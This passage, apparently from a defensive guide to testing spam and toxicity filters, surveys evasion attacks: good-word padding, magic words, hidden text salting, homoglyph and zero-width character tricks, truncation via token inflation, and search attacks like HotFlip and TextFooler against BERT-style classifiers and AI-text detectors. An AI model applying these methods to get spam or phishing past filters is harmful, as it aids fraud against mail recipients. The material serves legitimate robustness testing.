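A sender can try to learn one person's good words, as Graham-Cumming showed on his own mailbox. Adding random words got only 0.04% of his test spam delivered. He then sent himself 10,000 padded messages, each with a remote image that let him detect whether the message had been opened, and used the results to find a small set of words that would get a spam through. Blocking remote images defeats this method, and Stern and colleagues considered it hopelessly impractical for a mailing list of millions. It is more plausible against one valuable target, and the sender may not need 10,000 messages. In a 2004 discussion titled *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming reported collecting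 the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. About 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. Tests that imitate a targeted phisher should therefore include words from the recipient's public web pages.

Even a filter trained on one user's mail can also be vulnerable because of how it counts words. POPFile, the Bayesian filter that Graham-Cumming worked on, counted every repetition of a word as new evidence, whereas SpamBayes counted a word once per message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a pharmacy spam that POPFile had classified correctly and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In that user's mail, "one" was almost neutral, with a ham probability of 0.536 and a spam probability of 0.464. Each repetition lowered the logarithm of the spam odds by ln(0.536 / 0.464), or about 0.14. This logarithm was 8.7 for the original message, so about 61 repetitions would have made ham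 as likely as spam, and 1,000 brought the spam probability close to zero.

They estimated that a single common word would work 50% to 80% of the time, because that share of the common words they checked leaned towards ham in the mail of long-time POPFile users. They suggested capping the number of times a word counts, ignoring nearly neutral words or ignoring a longer list of common words. A test should include both one heavily repeated word and a list of different words, since a filter may resist only one of these attacks.

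Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that such attacks were real but "either impractical or defeatable". The evidence supported him for personal filters. His conclusion is less reassuring for a mail provider that uses one model for everyone, because a word list that works on one account can work on millions.

### From changed features back to words

First-N and Best-N try one word at a time and need the filter's verdict on each. A later method, known as the magic word attack, calculates which features to change and then looks for words that would change them. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) traces it to papers from 2021 and 2022.

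The attacker trains a substitute classifier on public mail. The classifier represents each message as a list of TF-IDF values, one for each word in the vocabulary. The value is high for a word that is frequent in this message but rare in others, and zero for a word that doesn't occur. An algorithm called projected gradient descent then changes these values in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the spam score. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the algorithm pulls the values back within that limit. It stops when the substitute classifies the message as ham.

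The result is a list of numbers that may not match any possible email. The attacker therefore looks for the words whose values changed most across many spams and keeps only those that appear in legitimate mail and never in spam. These words had a value of zero in the original messages and a positive value afterwards, so adding them to the text reproduces part of the calculated change. The attacker then adds the same few words to every spam and sends the messages to the real filter.

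With a purely linear classifier, the table of weights fixes the direction that most reduces the score, and the method mostly picks out the most negative entries. The method is more useful for classifiers without such a table. According to Tang and Li, the 2022 study found words with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates spam from ham by the widest possible gap, and used them successfully against decision trees, logistic regression and a small neural network.

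The attack depends heavily on the training mail. Tang and Li obtained 11 magic words, including "kaminski" and "enrononline", from a collection based on the energy company Enron's email, and 23, including "phonetic" and "workshop", from a linguistics mailing list. They also found 69 in a collection of text messages but didn't test them, because adding so many words would have changed a short message completely. A magic word from an old public collection may have no effect on a filter trained on current mail, so testers should derive the words again from mail similar to what the filter handles.

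Tang and Li added either the email words or sentences containing them to spam, then tested it on filters built from two neural language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The filters missed all the spam when the added text came at the beginning. They missed 27% to 53% when it came after the first sentence and 1% to 12% when it came at the end, compared with 0% to 11% of unaltered spam. Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the way language models use earlier text to interpret later text.

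Truncation may be a simpler explanation. Tang and Li cut every message to its first 32 tokens, and unusual names often split into several tokens each. A dozen such words at the start could use up most of the limit and push the sales pitch out of the classifier's input, while words added at the end of a longer email would never reach it. Tang and Li didn't test neutral padding of the same length, which would have separated the two explanations. Tests of any filter with an input limit need that control. If neutral padding works equally well, the operator should fix the limit before worrying about good words.

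### Words that only the filter reads

Tang and Li point out that a reader who sees a string of unrelated words at the top of an email is likely to dismiss it, and that moving the words further down makes them less effective. With hidden text salting, the sender avoids this problem by putting text in the email's source that the mail program doesn't display but the filter may still read.

Salt can lower a message's score on the invented filter in two ways. If the sender hides "Eugene Oregon" below the pitch, the recipient reads only "Cheap mortgage now", but the classifier also reads the hidden words and gives the message 0.5. Or the sender can hide a few random letters inside "mortgage". The recipient still reads the word, but the classifier doesn't recognise it, and the score falls to 1.0, as it did with "m0rtgage".

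Spammers were hiding added words more than twenty years ago. Graham-Cumming (2003) included "Invisible Ink" in a list of spammers' tricks. In the SpamBayes list thread *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, Malayter (2003) discussed a message padded with "almost white" text. He said the project had rejected most proposals to ignore such text because they hadn't caught more spam, since the links and headers were usually enough to identify these messages.

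Recent evidence comes mainly from companies that sell email security. The fullest account is from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which monitored the technique from March 2024 to July 2025. Talos found salt most often in the body of emails, frequently in attachments, and least often in the header and the preheader, the line of preview text that many inboxes show after the subject. One phishing email posing as the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield had a hidden preheader about soup recipes.

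The salt was usually characters, paragraphs or comments. Senders put random letters between the parts of a keyword, or inserted zero-width characters into a brand name such as Norton LifeLock. In *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (September 2026), Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported another set of invisible characters that phishers use to break up words. Hidden paragraphs usually had nothing to do with the visible message. For example, an attachment from February 2025 contained German phrases that didn't form proper sentences. Comments are notes in HTML or program code that software ignores when it displays a page. Phishers scattered them through the code of HTML attachments and through encoded links to make it harder for a scanner to piece the contents together.

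Apart from comments and zero-width characters, most salt depends on CSS, the styling language that controls how HTML looks. Talos grouped the methods into three kinds:

- **Text properties:** the sender makes the font tiny or gives it the same colour as the background.
- **Visibility and display:** the sender makes the text transparent or tells the mail program not to show it.
- **Clipping and sizing:** the sender puts the text in a box with no width, or cuts it off at the edge of a tiny rectangle.

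Senders often combine several of these hiding methods, partly because mail programs handle them differently. The soup recipe line was transparent, had height and width limits, and had an extra setting that hid it in Outlook.

Salt can also mislead a component that runs before the classifier. In January 2025, Cisco Talos published a phishing email that imitated the tool retailer Harbor Freight. All its visible text was English, but its source contained hidden French words and sentences. Microsoft's cloud filter recorded the language as French in a header it adds to each message. A filter that chooses its rules or model by language would have applied the wrong ones to this email, though Talos didn't show that the mistake changed the verdict. Testers can check this on their own system by hiding a paragraph in another language and recording the detected language and the final score. Talos also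 misled a small language model with hidden text.

### How common hidden text is

Talos searched emails that customers of Cisco's filter had reclassified between 30 July and 1 September 2025 for nine simple CSS settings that can hide content, such as a font size of zero, full transparency or a width of zero. It found the settings far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in ham. Talos showed the comparison in a plot but gave no rates in its text.

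The count doesn't measure salting directly, because legitimate email uses the same settings. Marketing messages hide tracking pixels, tiny images that let the sender detect when someone opens the email. Many newsletters contain separate layouts for phones and computers and hide whichever one doesn't fit the screen. Talos acknowledged both problems. The search must also have missed some salt, since zero-width characters and comments need no CSS. In a PayPal scam that Talos described, the hidden sentence had a font size of one pixel, which a search for a size of zero would not find.

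The sample also contains a disproportionate number of apparent mistakes, because customers reclassify a message when they disagree with the filter's verdict. Techniques that fool this filter may therefore be more common there than in ordinary mail. Cisco also sells the product that Talos recommends as protection. The difference between spam and ham is still plausible, but operators can't use this sample to estimate what share of incoming spam contains salt.

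*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another email security company, identified more than one million phishing emails that used text salting against AI-powered filters. This shows that phishers use the method on a large scale, but not how many of the emails reached an inbox because of it.

### A test for hidden text

A useful test starts with a blocked message and a list of words known to lower its score when they are visible. The tester makes one copy with the words visible and several others that each hide them by a different method, using at least one method from each of Talos's three kinds. The tester should send every copy through the complete filter as a real email, because feeding plain text to the classifier skips the step where the filter extracts text from HTML. The tester should also open the copies with hidden words in the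 mail programs that recipients use, to confirm that the words don't appear.

Comparing the scores shows how the filter treats hidden words. On the invented filter, the original scores 2.5 and the visibly padded copy 0.5. If a hidden copy also scores 0.5, the filter treats the hidden words as ordinary text. If it scores 2.5, the filter has discarded them. A score above 2.5 would suggest that the filter counts the use of hidden text as a sign of spam. Results may differ between hiding methods, because a program that removes text with a font size of zero may keep text in a box with no width.

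The tester should make separate copies of the test message with hidden letters (salt) inside keywords. A filter that removes the hidden letters but leaves a gap in their place will split "mortgage" into two unfamiliar fragments, and the message will still pass. The tester should therefore check the extracted text as well as the score, if the filter makes that text available.

The same run should include legitimate newsletters with hidden preview lines, tracking pixels and separate phone layouts. If an operator responds to salting by blocking every email with hidden content, the filter will block many of these newsletters. If the operator strips the hidden content instead, they need to check that the newsletters still score as ham.

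## Testing against altered spellings and characters

Altered spellings such as "m0rtgage" weaken the evidence a filter finds in the sales pitch, whereas added words outweigh it. A filter that copes with digits in place of letters may still fail against other disguises. Salman and colleagues found that training SMS spam classifiers on altered messages protected them almost completely against similar alterations, but left them substantially vulnerable to homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes. Testers should therefore include every type of alteration in the test set and report the results for each type separately.

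### What the reader sees and what the filter receives

Software stores each character as a number. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) counted 143,859 characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers. The Latin "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is U+0430. The table shows "mortgage" altered in seven ways and 贷款, the Chinese word for a loan, altered in two.

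| Change | Reader sees | Filter receives |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | morrtgage | the misspelled word |
| Digit for a letter | m0rtgage | a word with a digit in it |
| Punctuation or spacing | mort.gage, m o r t g a g e | two pieces and a full stop, or eight single letters |
| Homoglyph | mortgage | "mortg", Cyrillic а (U+0430), "ge" |
| Zero-width character | mortgage | "mort", U+200B, "gage" |
| Reordering control | mortgage | U+202E, then "egagtrom" |
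| Deletion control | mortgage | "mortx", a backspace (U+0008), "gage" |
| Chinese sound-alike | 代款, which sounds like "loan" | a different first character |
| Chinese look-alike | 货款, which resembles "loan" | the ordinary word for a payment for goods |

Typos, digits and stray punctuation are visible, so the reader has to work out the intended word. Homoglyphs usually go unnoticed, though this depends on the font. Some come from the same alphabet as the letter they replace. In July 2000, scammers collected PayPal passwords through "paypaI.com", which has a capital I in place of the lower-case L.

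Unicode's full list of lookalikes contains 1,861 substitutes for plain English characters. The table in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, contains 47. Those 47 covered almost every swap in a widely used benchmark, but missed one of the benchmark's two lookalikes for capital I. If testers choose lookalikes from the same short table that the filter uses to undo them, the filter will look better than it is. Testers should sample from the full list and discard any character that looks wrong in the recipients' mail programs.

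Zero-width and reordering characters have legitimate uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of disguised computer code, explains that the zero-width character U+200C keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Reordering controls help software display Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, alongside English. Boucher and colleagues used a reordering control to disguise a payment instruction. The reader saw "account 1234", but the software received the control character followed by "4321", and a translation program put account 4321 into its French version. A backspace in the text works only if the program that displays the message applies it. Testers should check that each control character is still in the message after delivery, as Salman and colleagues did.

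Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation. 代 sounds like 贷 and forms its upper half, so a reader can easily guess that 代款 means 贷款 (loan). 货 sounds different but looks the same as 贷 except for part of its upper half. Both substitutes are common characters, so a rule that looks for unusual symbols won't find them, and 货款 is a normal business term that may well count as ham. A fluent reader has to judge whether the intended meaning is still clear, because that depends on the rest of the sentence.

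Similar swaps exist in other languages. In *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, Laatyaoui and Saber (2026) exchanged Arabic consonants that sound alike, such as the two kinds of "s", or added a silent letter. Both are common spelling mistakes. The researchers altered one, two or five of the most influential words in each book review, and the accuracy of a classifier that labelled reviews as positive or negative fell by only 3.44% on average. The classifier was weak, with 74% accuracy before the attack, and its vocabulary came from English text, so a model built for Arabic might respond quite differently.

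### Unknown words, fragments and missing endings

An altered word may drop out of the calculation, as "m0rtgage" does in the invented filter. Many neural classifiers replace anything their tokeniser can't represent with a placeholder token. A disguised "mortgage" and a disguised "meeting" then become the same token, and the classifier has to rely on the surrounding words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) tested this on automated fact-checkers, using a search to decide which characters to alter. The search often changed names and main verbs, which the fact-checkers needed to match evidence to a claim.

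More often, a modern tokeniser splits the altered word into fragments that carry little of its meaning. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes this effect in detectors of AI-written text, and *NormDetect* (2026) measures it. Restoring the normal letters in documents with homoglyphs reduced their average length from 489 tokens to 327. Removing zero-width characters from documents that contained them reduced the average from 506 to 279. The detector identified 75.5% of AI-written documents when they were unaltered, 4.2% when they contained homoglyphs and 2.0% when they contained zero-width characters.

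However, fragments don't always help the sender. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) tested seven detectors of AI-written text on the same benchmark. One was Binoculars, which also supplied the scores in *NormDetect*. It compares the predictions of two language models. Another detector measured how probable the text was under a single language model.

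| Share of AI-written texts detected | Unaltered | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 80% | 38% | 99% |
| Single-model probability | 61% | 91% | 100% |

The second detector treats predictable text as machine-written. Text with the same invisible character after every letter is highly repetitive, which probably makes it easy to predict.

Different thresholds may explain why the Binoculars result for zero-width characters appears to contradict *NormDetect*. *NormDetect* allowed only 0.1% false positives, which put its cut-off near 0.80. Texts with zero-width characters averaged 0.85, just on the human side. Li and colleagues allowed about 5%, which would raise the cut-off, perhaps enough to catch nearly all of these texts. Homoglyph texts averaged 0.93 in *NormDetect*, and most got past the detector in both studies. A spam filter's result may depend just as heavily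 on its threshold, so testers should use the same threshold as the deployed filter.

The extra tokens can also push the end of a message past the classifier's input limit. Li and colleagues gave their detectors at most 512 tokens of each text, which cut off the end of 5.2% of the unaltered texts, 87.3% of the texts with homoglyphs and 99.4% of the texts with zero-width spaces. Losing the end may matter little to a detector of AI-written text, because the rest of the text usually has the same author, but a spam filter may miss the pitch if it comes at the end.

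A sender can hide a pitch from a classifier by opening with a harmless greeting of 60 words, or about 300 letters, and putting a zero-width space after each letter. If each letter and each zero-width space takes one token, the greeting takes up about 600 tokens, and a classifier with a 512-token limit never receives the pitch, "Cheap mortgage now". The recipient still sees an ordinary greeting followed by the pitch. The trick fails if the tokeniser discards zero-width characters, as some do. Testers can check for this weakness by sending the message twice, first with the altered greeting before the pitch and then with it after. If only the first version gets past the filter, truncation is the likely cause.

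### Two early attacks on toxicity classifiers

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Perspective, a service that Google and its sister company Jigsaw had just launched to score how toxic a comment is. They took nine example phrases from the service's website, with scores between 79% and 91%, and altered the insulting words by hand, adding a dot, repeating a letter, swapping two letters or putting spaces between all the letters. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%. In one phrase, changing "stupid" to "st.upid" reduced the score from 86% to 2%.

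A change that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an abusive poster could keep a list of successful spellings. But the service coped fairly well when the researchers altered the toxic words in a phrase at random, and it gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34%.

Hosseini and colleagues also added "not" to the phrases, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. Perspective's scores apparently depended more on individual words than on the meaning of the sentence, which would explain why altering one or two words was enough. The experiment used nine hand-picked phrases, so it can't show how often such changes would have worked on real comments.

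Boucher and colleagues tested eight models for five language tasks, including toxicity detection, against changes that readers can't see: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. An automated search used only the models' outputs to choose where to put the changes. One change significantly reduced performance, and three made most of the models practically useless. The attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. Every system they tested was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

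In the paper's toxicity example, the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" scored 96.8%. The search inserted five extra letters, each followed by a backspace that removed it from the display, and the score fell to 8.2%. A filter that deletes each backspace and the letter before it would have restored the original sentence. The result therefore reflects the lack of any cleaning before the text reached the model more than how well the model understood insults. The attack is still useful for testing that cleaning step, and TextAttack, an open-source library for testing language models, includes a ready-made version with all four kinds of change.

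### How many characters it takes

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured how the effect of homoglyphs changes as they replace more of a text's characters. Following the method in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020), they tested a detector that uses the language model RoBERTa to identify AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the AI-written texts evade detection. The share rose to 32% when they replaced 10% of the characters and 41% when they replaced 20%. Replacing 30% had no further effect.

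The shape of this curve is more informative than its height. The detector also labelled 76% of formal human writing as machine-written, so it may have kept flagging many of the altered texts only because it flagged most formal text. A spam classifier could level off at a much higher or lower rate. Testers should try several amounts of change, since a test at 30% alone would not have shown that half as many substitutions worked almost as well.

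A percentage also doesn't show which characters changed. "Cheap mortgage now" has 16 letters, so replacing any one of them changes about 6% of the letters. Replacing the "a" in "mortgage" lowers the invented filter's score by 1.5, but replacing the "o" in "now" doesn't change the score.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, showed how much the choice matters in a later test of Perspective. They used 200 toxic comments and a collection of altered spellings from real online posts. The service detected 95% of the original comments. When they altered words at random, it detected 90% with a quarter of each comment altered and 82% with half altered. When a search chose the most damaging alterations, including some made by software, it detected only 12%. (They call these figures precision, but in a sample of only toxic comments they amount to the share detected.)

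In a small experiment, fixed changes to spam messages had little effect. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on a public collection of text messages, and it classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They then altered a few spam messages by replacing some letters with digits, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. In the examples they show, none of these changes caused the classifier to relabel a spam message as legitimate. The classifier missed one spam message in its original form but gave it a spam probability near 1 after the substitutions. Digits inside words may have been a sign of spam in the training messages.

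The experiment used too few messages to establish that DistilBERT resists altered spellings. It does show that a classifier tested on a fixed list of changes can look robust when nobody has searched for its weak points. Testers who use a fixed list should claim resistance only to those changes. That resistance may be enough against an abusive poster who makes a handful of attempts, but not against a bulk spammer who can make thousands of queries.

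### What people write

Researchers' tools for altering text make changes that people seldom make. Le and colleagues compared three of these tools with a collection they had built of more than 600,000 altered spellings. The spellings came from 18 million sentences, mostly online comments. To build the collection, they grouped words by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code. Their version also treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". For each word, they kept the spellings that shared its code and differed from it by only a few characters.

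The collection includes changes that a simple typo generator would miss. People write "democRATs" to add an insult, "de-pres-sion" with hyphens, "diiirty" with repeated letters and "republikan" to keep the sound. Le and colleagues used each method to alter more than 3,000 offensive words and counted how many of the altered spellings appeared in 34 million news comments. They also measured how often each method got toxic comments past a RoBERTa classifier, before and after software removed accents, replaced homoglyphs and corrected spelling.

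| Source of alterations | Found in news comments | Attack success, no cleaning | Attack success, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, accented letters | 0.13% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug, homoglyphs | 0.27% | 52% | 2% |
| TextBugger, typo-like edits | 7.1% | 77% | 68% |
| Human-written collection | 55.7% | 84% | 80% |

VIPER appears to be the most dangerous attack only when the filter doesn't clean the text. Against BERT, which removes accents by default, it succeeded at most 13% of the time even without the extra cleaning. Cleaning did little to weaken the human-written changes. Spelling correctors typically use a list of common mistakes and a limit on how much a word can differ from the correct spelling, and a writer can exceed that limit by repeating a letter a few more times. A filter that preserves capitals also has to handle spellings such as "democRATs", which a filter that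 ignores capitals would treat as the normal word.

The 55.7% is partly due to the collection's sources, which included other news comments, but the gap between 55.7% and less than 1% is too large for that to be the only reason. Readers also judged that human-written changes preserved meaning better than TextBugger's, which turned "garbage" into "gabrage" and "dumb" into "dub".

These findings apply best to abusive posters, who type their own comments. Spammers compose messages with software, which can insert characters that aren't on a keyboard. In 2018, SpamAssassin's developers were already discussing zero-width characters in sextortion emails, whose senders threaten to reveal sexual material about the recipient. Phishers still use invisible characters to break up words. Rarity in news comments is therefore not a reason to leave a machine-made change out of a mail filter's test.

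Operators can build their own collection of altered spellings from blocked mail and user reports by grouping words that sound alike, as Le and colleagues did. Their extended version of Soundex works only for English, and a second pass should look for words that mix alphabets or contain invisible characters. Testers should put some of these spellings in subject lines as well as in the body. Email encodes unusual characters in the subject separately, so a filter may handle them correctly in one and not the other.

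### Legitimate messages with unusual characters

A filter that blocked all unusual characters would catch every altered message, so it would look excellent in a test that used only altered spam. *Attacking Only Half the Data* shows this problem in RADAR, another detector of AI-written text. RADAR's score is the probability that it ranks a random AI-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under one attack, RADAR scored 0.96 when the researchers altered only the AI-written texts, but 0.57 when they altered the human texts in the same way, because it had mostly been detecting the alteration.

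The same comparison works for spam. Testers can apply each type of change to a sample of legitimate messages and count how many the filter blocks. If it blocks nearly all of them, it is probably reacting to the altered characters rather than the message's meaning. That may be acceptable for a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word, which few honest senders would type, but not for zero-width characters in general, because Persian spelling requires them and many emoji contain them.

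Artificially altered legitimate mail can't replace real messages for measuring false positives. The test set also needs real legitimate mail in several alphabets, with accented names, emoji, product codes that mix letters and digits, and senders' own typing mistakes.

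## Searching for the smallest change that flips the verdict

An automated search tries changes on each blocked message, uses the filter's response to choose the next change, and stops when the filter delivers the message. If the search fails, that is better evidence of robustness than blocking a fixed list of altered spellings, but it isn't proof, because any search covers only a small part of what a sender could write.

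### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides every attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints on the result and a search rule. Its open-source library lets a tester replace one part and keep the rest, and it came with 16 published attacks built this way.

For a spam filter, the goal is to get a blocked message delivered. Many published attacks count any wrong label as a success, including when a legitimate message is blocked, which doesn't help a spammer. The allowed changes might be typos, lookalike letters or synonyms. The constraints discard some versions, such as those that change the link, alter more than a tenth of the words or score too low on an automatic check that the meaning is preserved. The search rule decides which changes to try and in what order.

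In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found that earlier research often introduced a new search rule together with different constraints, which made it impossible to tell which change made the difference. They compared search rules using three sources of replacement words, each with its own constraints. Against one target, a version of BERT trained to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, the same simple search succeeded on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of the reviews, depending on the source. When the source stayed the same, the best and worst search rules were never more than about 24 percentage points apart. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the allowed changes and constraints.

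TextAttack works with any classifier that takes text and returns scores. To test a mail filter with it, the tester has to write a short program that puts each candidate into a complete email, sends it through the whole filter and returns the score.

### Scoring words by replacement

Trying every combination of changes is feasible only for very short messages. If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions. With three replacements per word, a five-word message has 1,023 versions and a 50-word message has about 10³⁰. Most searches therefore begin by finding the words that most affect the classifier's output.

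A common method replaces one word at a time with the placeholder for unknown words and measures how far the score falls:

importance of word i = score of the full message − score with word i made unknown

In the invented filter, this just recovers the weights, so "mortgage" has an importance of 1.5. Suppose a neural classifier replaces the table of weights, still blocks anything that scores above 1.0, and gives "Cheap mortgage now, reply today" a score of 2.5.

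| Word made unknown | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| mortgage | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| now | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| reply | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| today | 2.6 | −0.1 |

The search has used six queries so far, one for the full message and one for each word. It then works down the ranking, tries three misspellings of each word and keeps the one that lowers the score most. "M0rtgage" lowers the score to 1.4, "cheep" to 1.1 and "rep1y" to 0.8. The filter delivers the message after 15 queries and three changes.

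One of those changes may be unnecessary. If the tester restores "mortgage" and the score rises only to 0.9, the message still passes with two changes. This can happen in a neural classifier when "mortgage" raises the score a lot beside "cheap" and "reply" but little without them. Testing whether each change can be undone takes one query per altered word, and here it also restores the word the sender most wants the recipient to read.

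Importance scores can mislead when several words in a message provide the same evidence of spam. If a message contains both "mortgage" and "refinance", making either word unknown to the filter may hardly change the spam score, because the filter can still identify the message as spam from the other. Both words then rank low in importance, although altering them together would flip the verdict.

The method also needs a detailed score. With a checker that returns whole numbers from 0 to 10, many words would have an importance of zero. If the filter returns only a verdict, making one word unknown will usually not change the verdict. First-N and Best-N avoid this problem by starting from a message close to the threshold, but they need thousands of queries.

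### Greedy, beam and gradient-guided search

For a 50-word message, ranking the words takes 51 queries. Trying five spellings for each of the ten highest-ranked words adds 50, for a total of 101.

A full greedy search skips the ranking. At every step, it tries every allowed change to every unaltered word and keeps the best one. Ten changes to the same message would take 2,276 queries. A ranking made at the start can go out of date as words change, but a full search avoids this by measuring each word's effect again after every change.

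Greedy search can still miss a good combination because it keeps only one version of the message at each step, while beam search keeps several. In the five-word example, a greedy search would keep the version with "m0rtgage", which scores 1.4, and discard the one with "cheep", which scores 1.9. A beam search that keeps two versions would try further changes to both, and could find on the next step that "cheep" and "rep1y" together score 0.9. With eight versions kept at each step, making ten changes to the 50-word message would take up to 16,451 queries.

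Yoo and colleagues measured this trade-off. The table shows their results for attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews, where the only allowed changes were replacing words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. Particle swarm optimisation, the last method, keeps a population of altered messages and repeatedly combines them with the best versions found so far.

| Search rule | Attack success rate | Average queries |
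|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Importance ranking, by replacement | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, keeping eight versions | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The ranking barely helped here, but with another source of synonyms it raised the success rate from 72.3% to 92.3%. Testers should include a random order as a baseline. Otherwise, they may credit the ranking with successes that came from the allowed changes.

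Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or small query budgets, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. A tester imitating a bulk spammer could reasonably use beam search if the filter reveals scores. An abusive poster with a handful of attempts would not have enough queries even to rank the words of a short comment.

An operator who has the classifier's internals can search with far fewer runs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient, which describes how the classifier's error would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. If J is the error, the estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at one position is:

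estimated rise in error = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

In the invented filter, the same subtraction works on words and is exact. Replacing "mortgage" with "Eugene" changes the score by −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5. In a neural network the result is an estimate, because swapping one character for another is not a tiny change. A 300-character message written in an alphabet of 70 characters has 20,700 possible single replacements, and the classifier can estimate the effect of them all by running once forwards and once backwards. HotFlip then makes the most promising replacements, recalculates the gradient and continues with a beam search.

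Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. The search could change up to 10% of the characters, but on average it changed only 4.18% to produce a wrong label. The beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the stories even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in its mistake. The greedy version did worse, especially when high confidence was required.

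Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one or two words per text and required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. Under those rules, they flipped the verdict on only 41 movie reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

HotFlip's estimates are also less reliable for a classifier that uses subword tokens, because changing one letter can replace several tokens at once. The gradient covers only the classifier, not the steps that clean the text beforehand. An operator should therefore run every successful result through the complete filter.

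### DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler

Three attacks from 2018 and 2019 still appear in many robustness tests. All three rank the words in a text and then alter them in that order, but they differ in how they rank the words and what they change.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, a program that misspells words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. It scores each word by how much the classifier's output changes when that word is added to the words before it. In a message that begins "Cheap mortgage", this is the output for "Cheap mortgage" minus the output for "Cheap". The program then makes the same comparison using the words after it and adds the two results, with an adjustable weight on the second. Since each comparison uses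 only part of the message, a word can rank high even if a later word provides the same evidence.

The targets were LSTMs, neural networks that read a text in order and carry information forward from one word to the next. On the Enron collection, where emails averaged 149 words, changing 20 words per email (about 13% of the text) cut one LSTM's accuracy from 99% to 40%. Misspelling 20 random words cut it to 75%, so well over a third of the drop didn't depend on the ranking. Ranking words by the effect of deleting each one did worse than random choice, leaving accuracy at 83%.

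The 40% accuracy covers both ham and spam, and DeepWordBug tries to change the label in either direction, so the figure is not the share of spam that the classifier still caught. These LSTMs also treated every misspelling outside their dictionary as the same unknown word, which many filters no longer do. In a later version of the experiment, Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 single-letter replacements per email. Their best ranking cut an LSTM's accuracy on Enron from 96% to 26%, but the accuracy of a network that read individual characters fell only from 96% to 75%.

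*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) adds more kinds of change and uses fewer queries on long texts. It first has the classifier score each sentence separately. It discards sentences that the classifier labels differently from the whole text and starts with the highest-scoring one that remains. It then ranks the words in that sentence by deleting each in turn. For a 50-word message made up of five equal sentences, finding the first word to alter takes about 15 queries instead of 51. The shortcut could fail if each sentence looks harmless by itself.

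For each selected word, TextBugger tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one that has a similar vector. It keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and stops if the text becomes too different from the original. It succeeded on every movie review tested against two commercial services that label text as positive or negative. Li and colleagues also fooled classifiers for toxic comments. They reported the weaknesses to the companies, which said they would fix them.

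TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), makes no misspellings, so a spelling corrector won't undo its changes. It ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output, and skips common function words such as "the". For each remaining word, it looks up as many as 50 words with similar vectors and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It then discards any replacement that changes the vector of the whole sentence too much. If any remaining replacement flips the label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it uses the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

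BERT's results on three of the five classification tasks were:

| Text | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, short | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On the short movie reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of an older type of network from 78.0% to 2.8% by changing about three words per review. HotFlip had flipped the verdict on only 2% of similar reviews with the same type of network, probably in large part because it followed a stricter similarity rule and made at most two changes. Jin and colleagues did not test spam, where a sender has less freedom to replace words because the message must still convey the offer.

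### Six spam classifiers and three rankings

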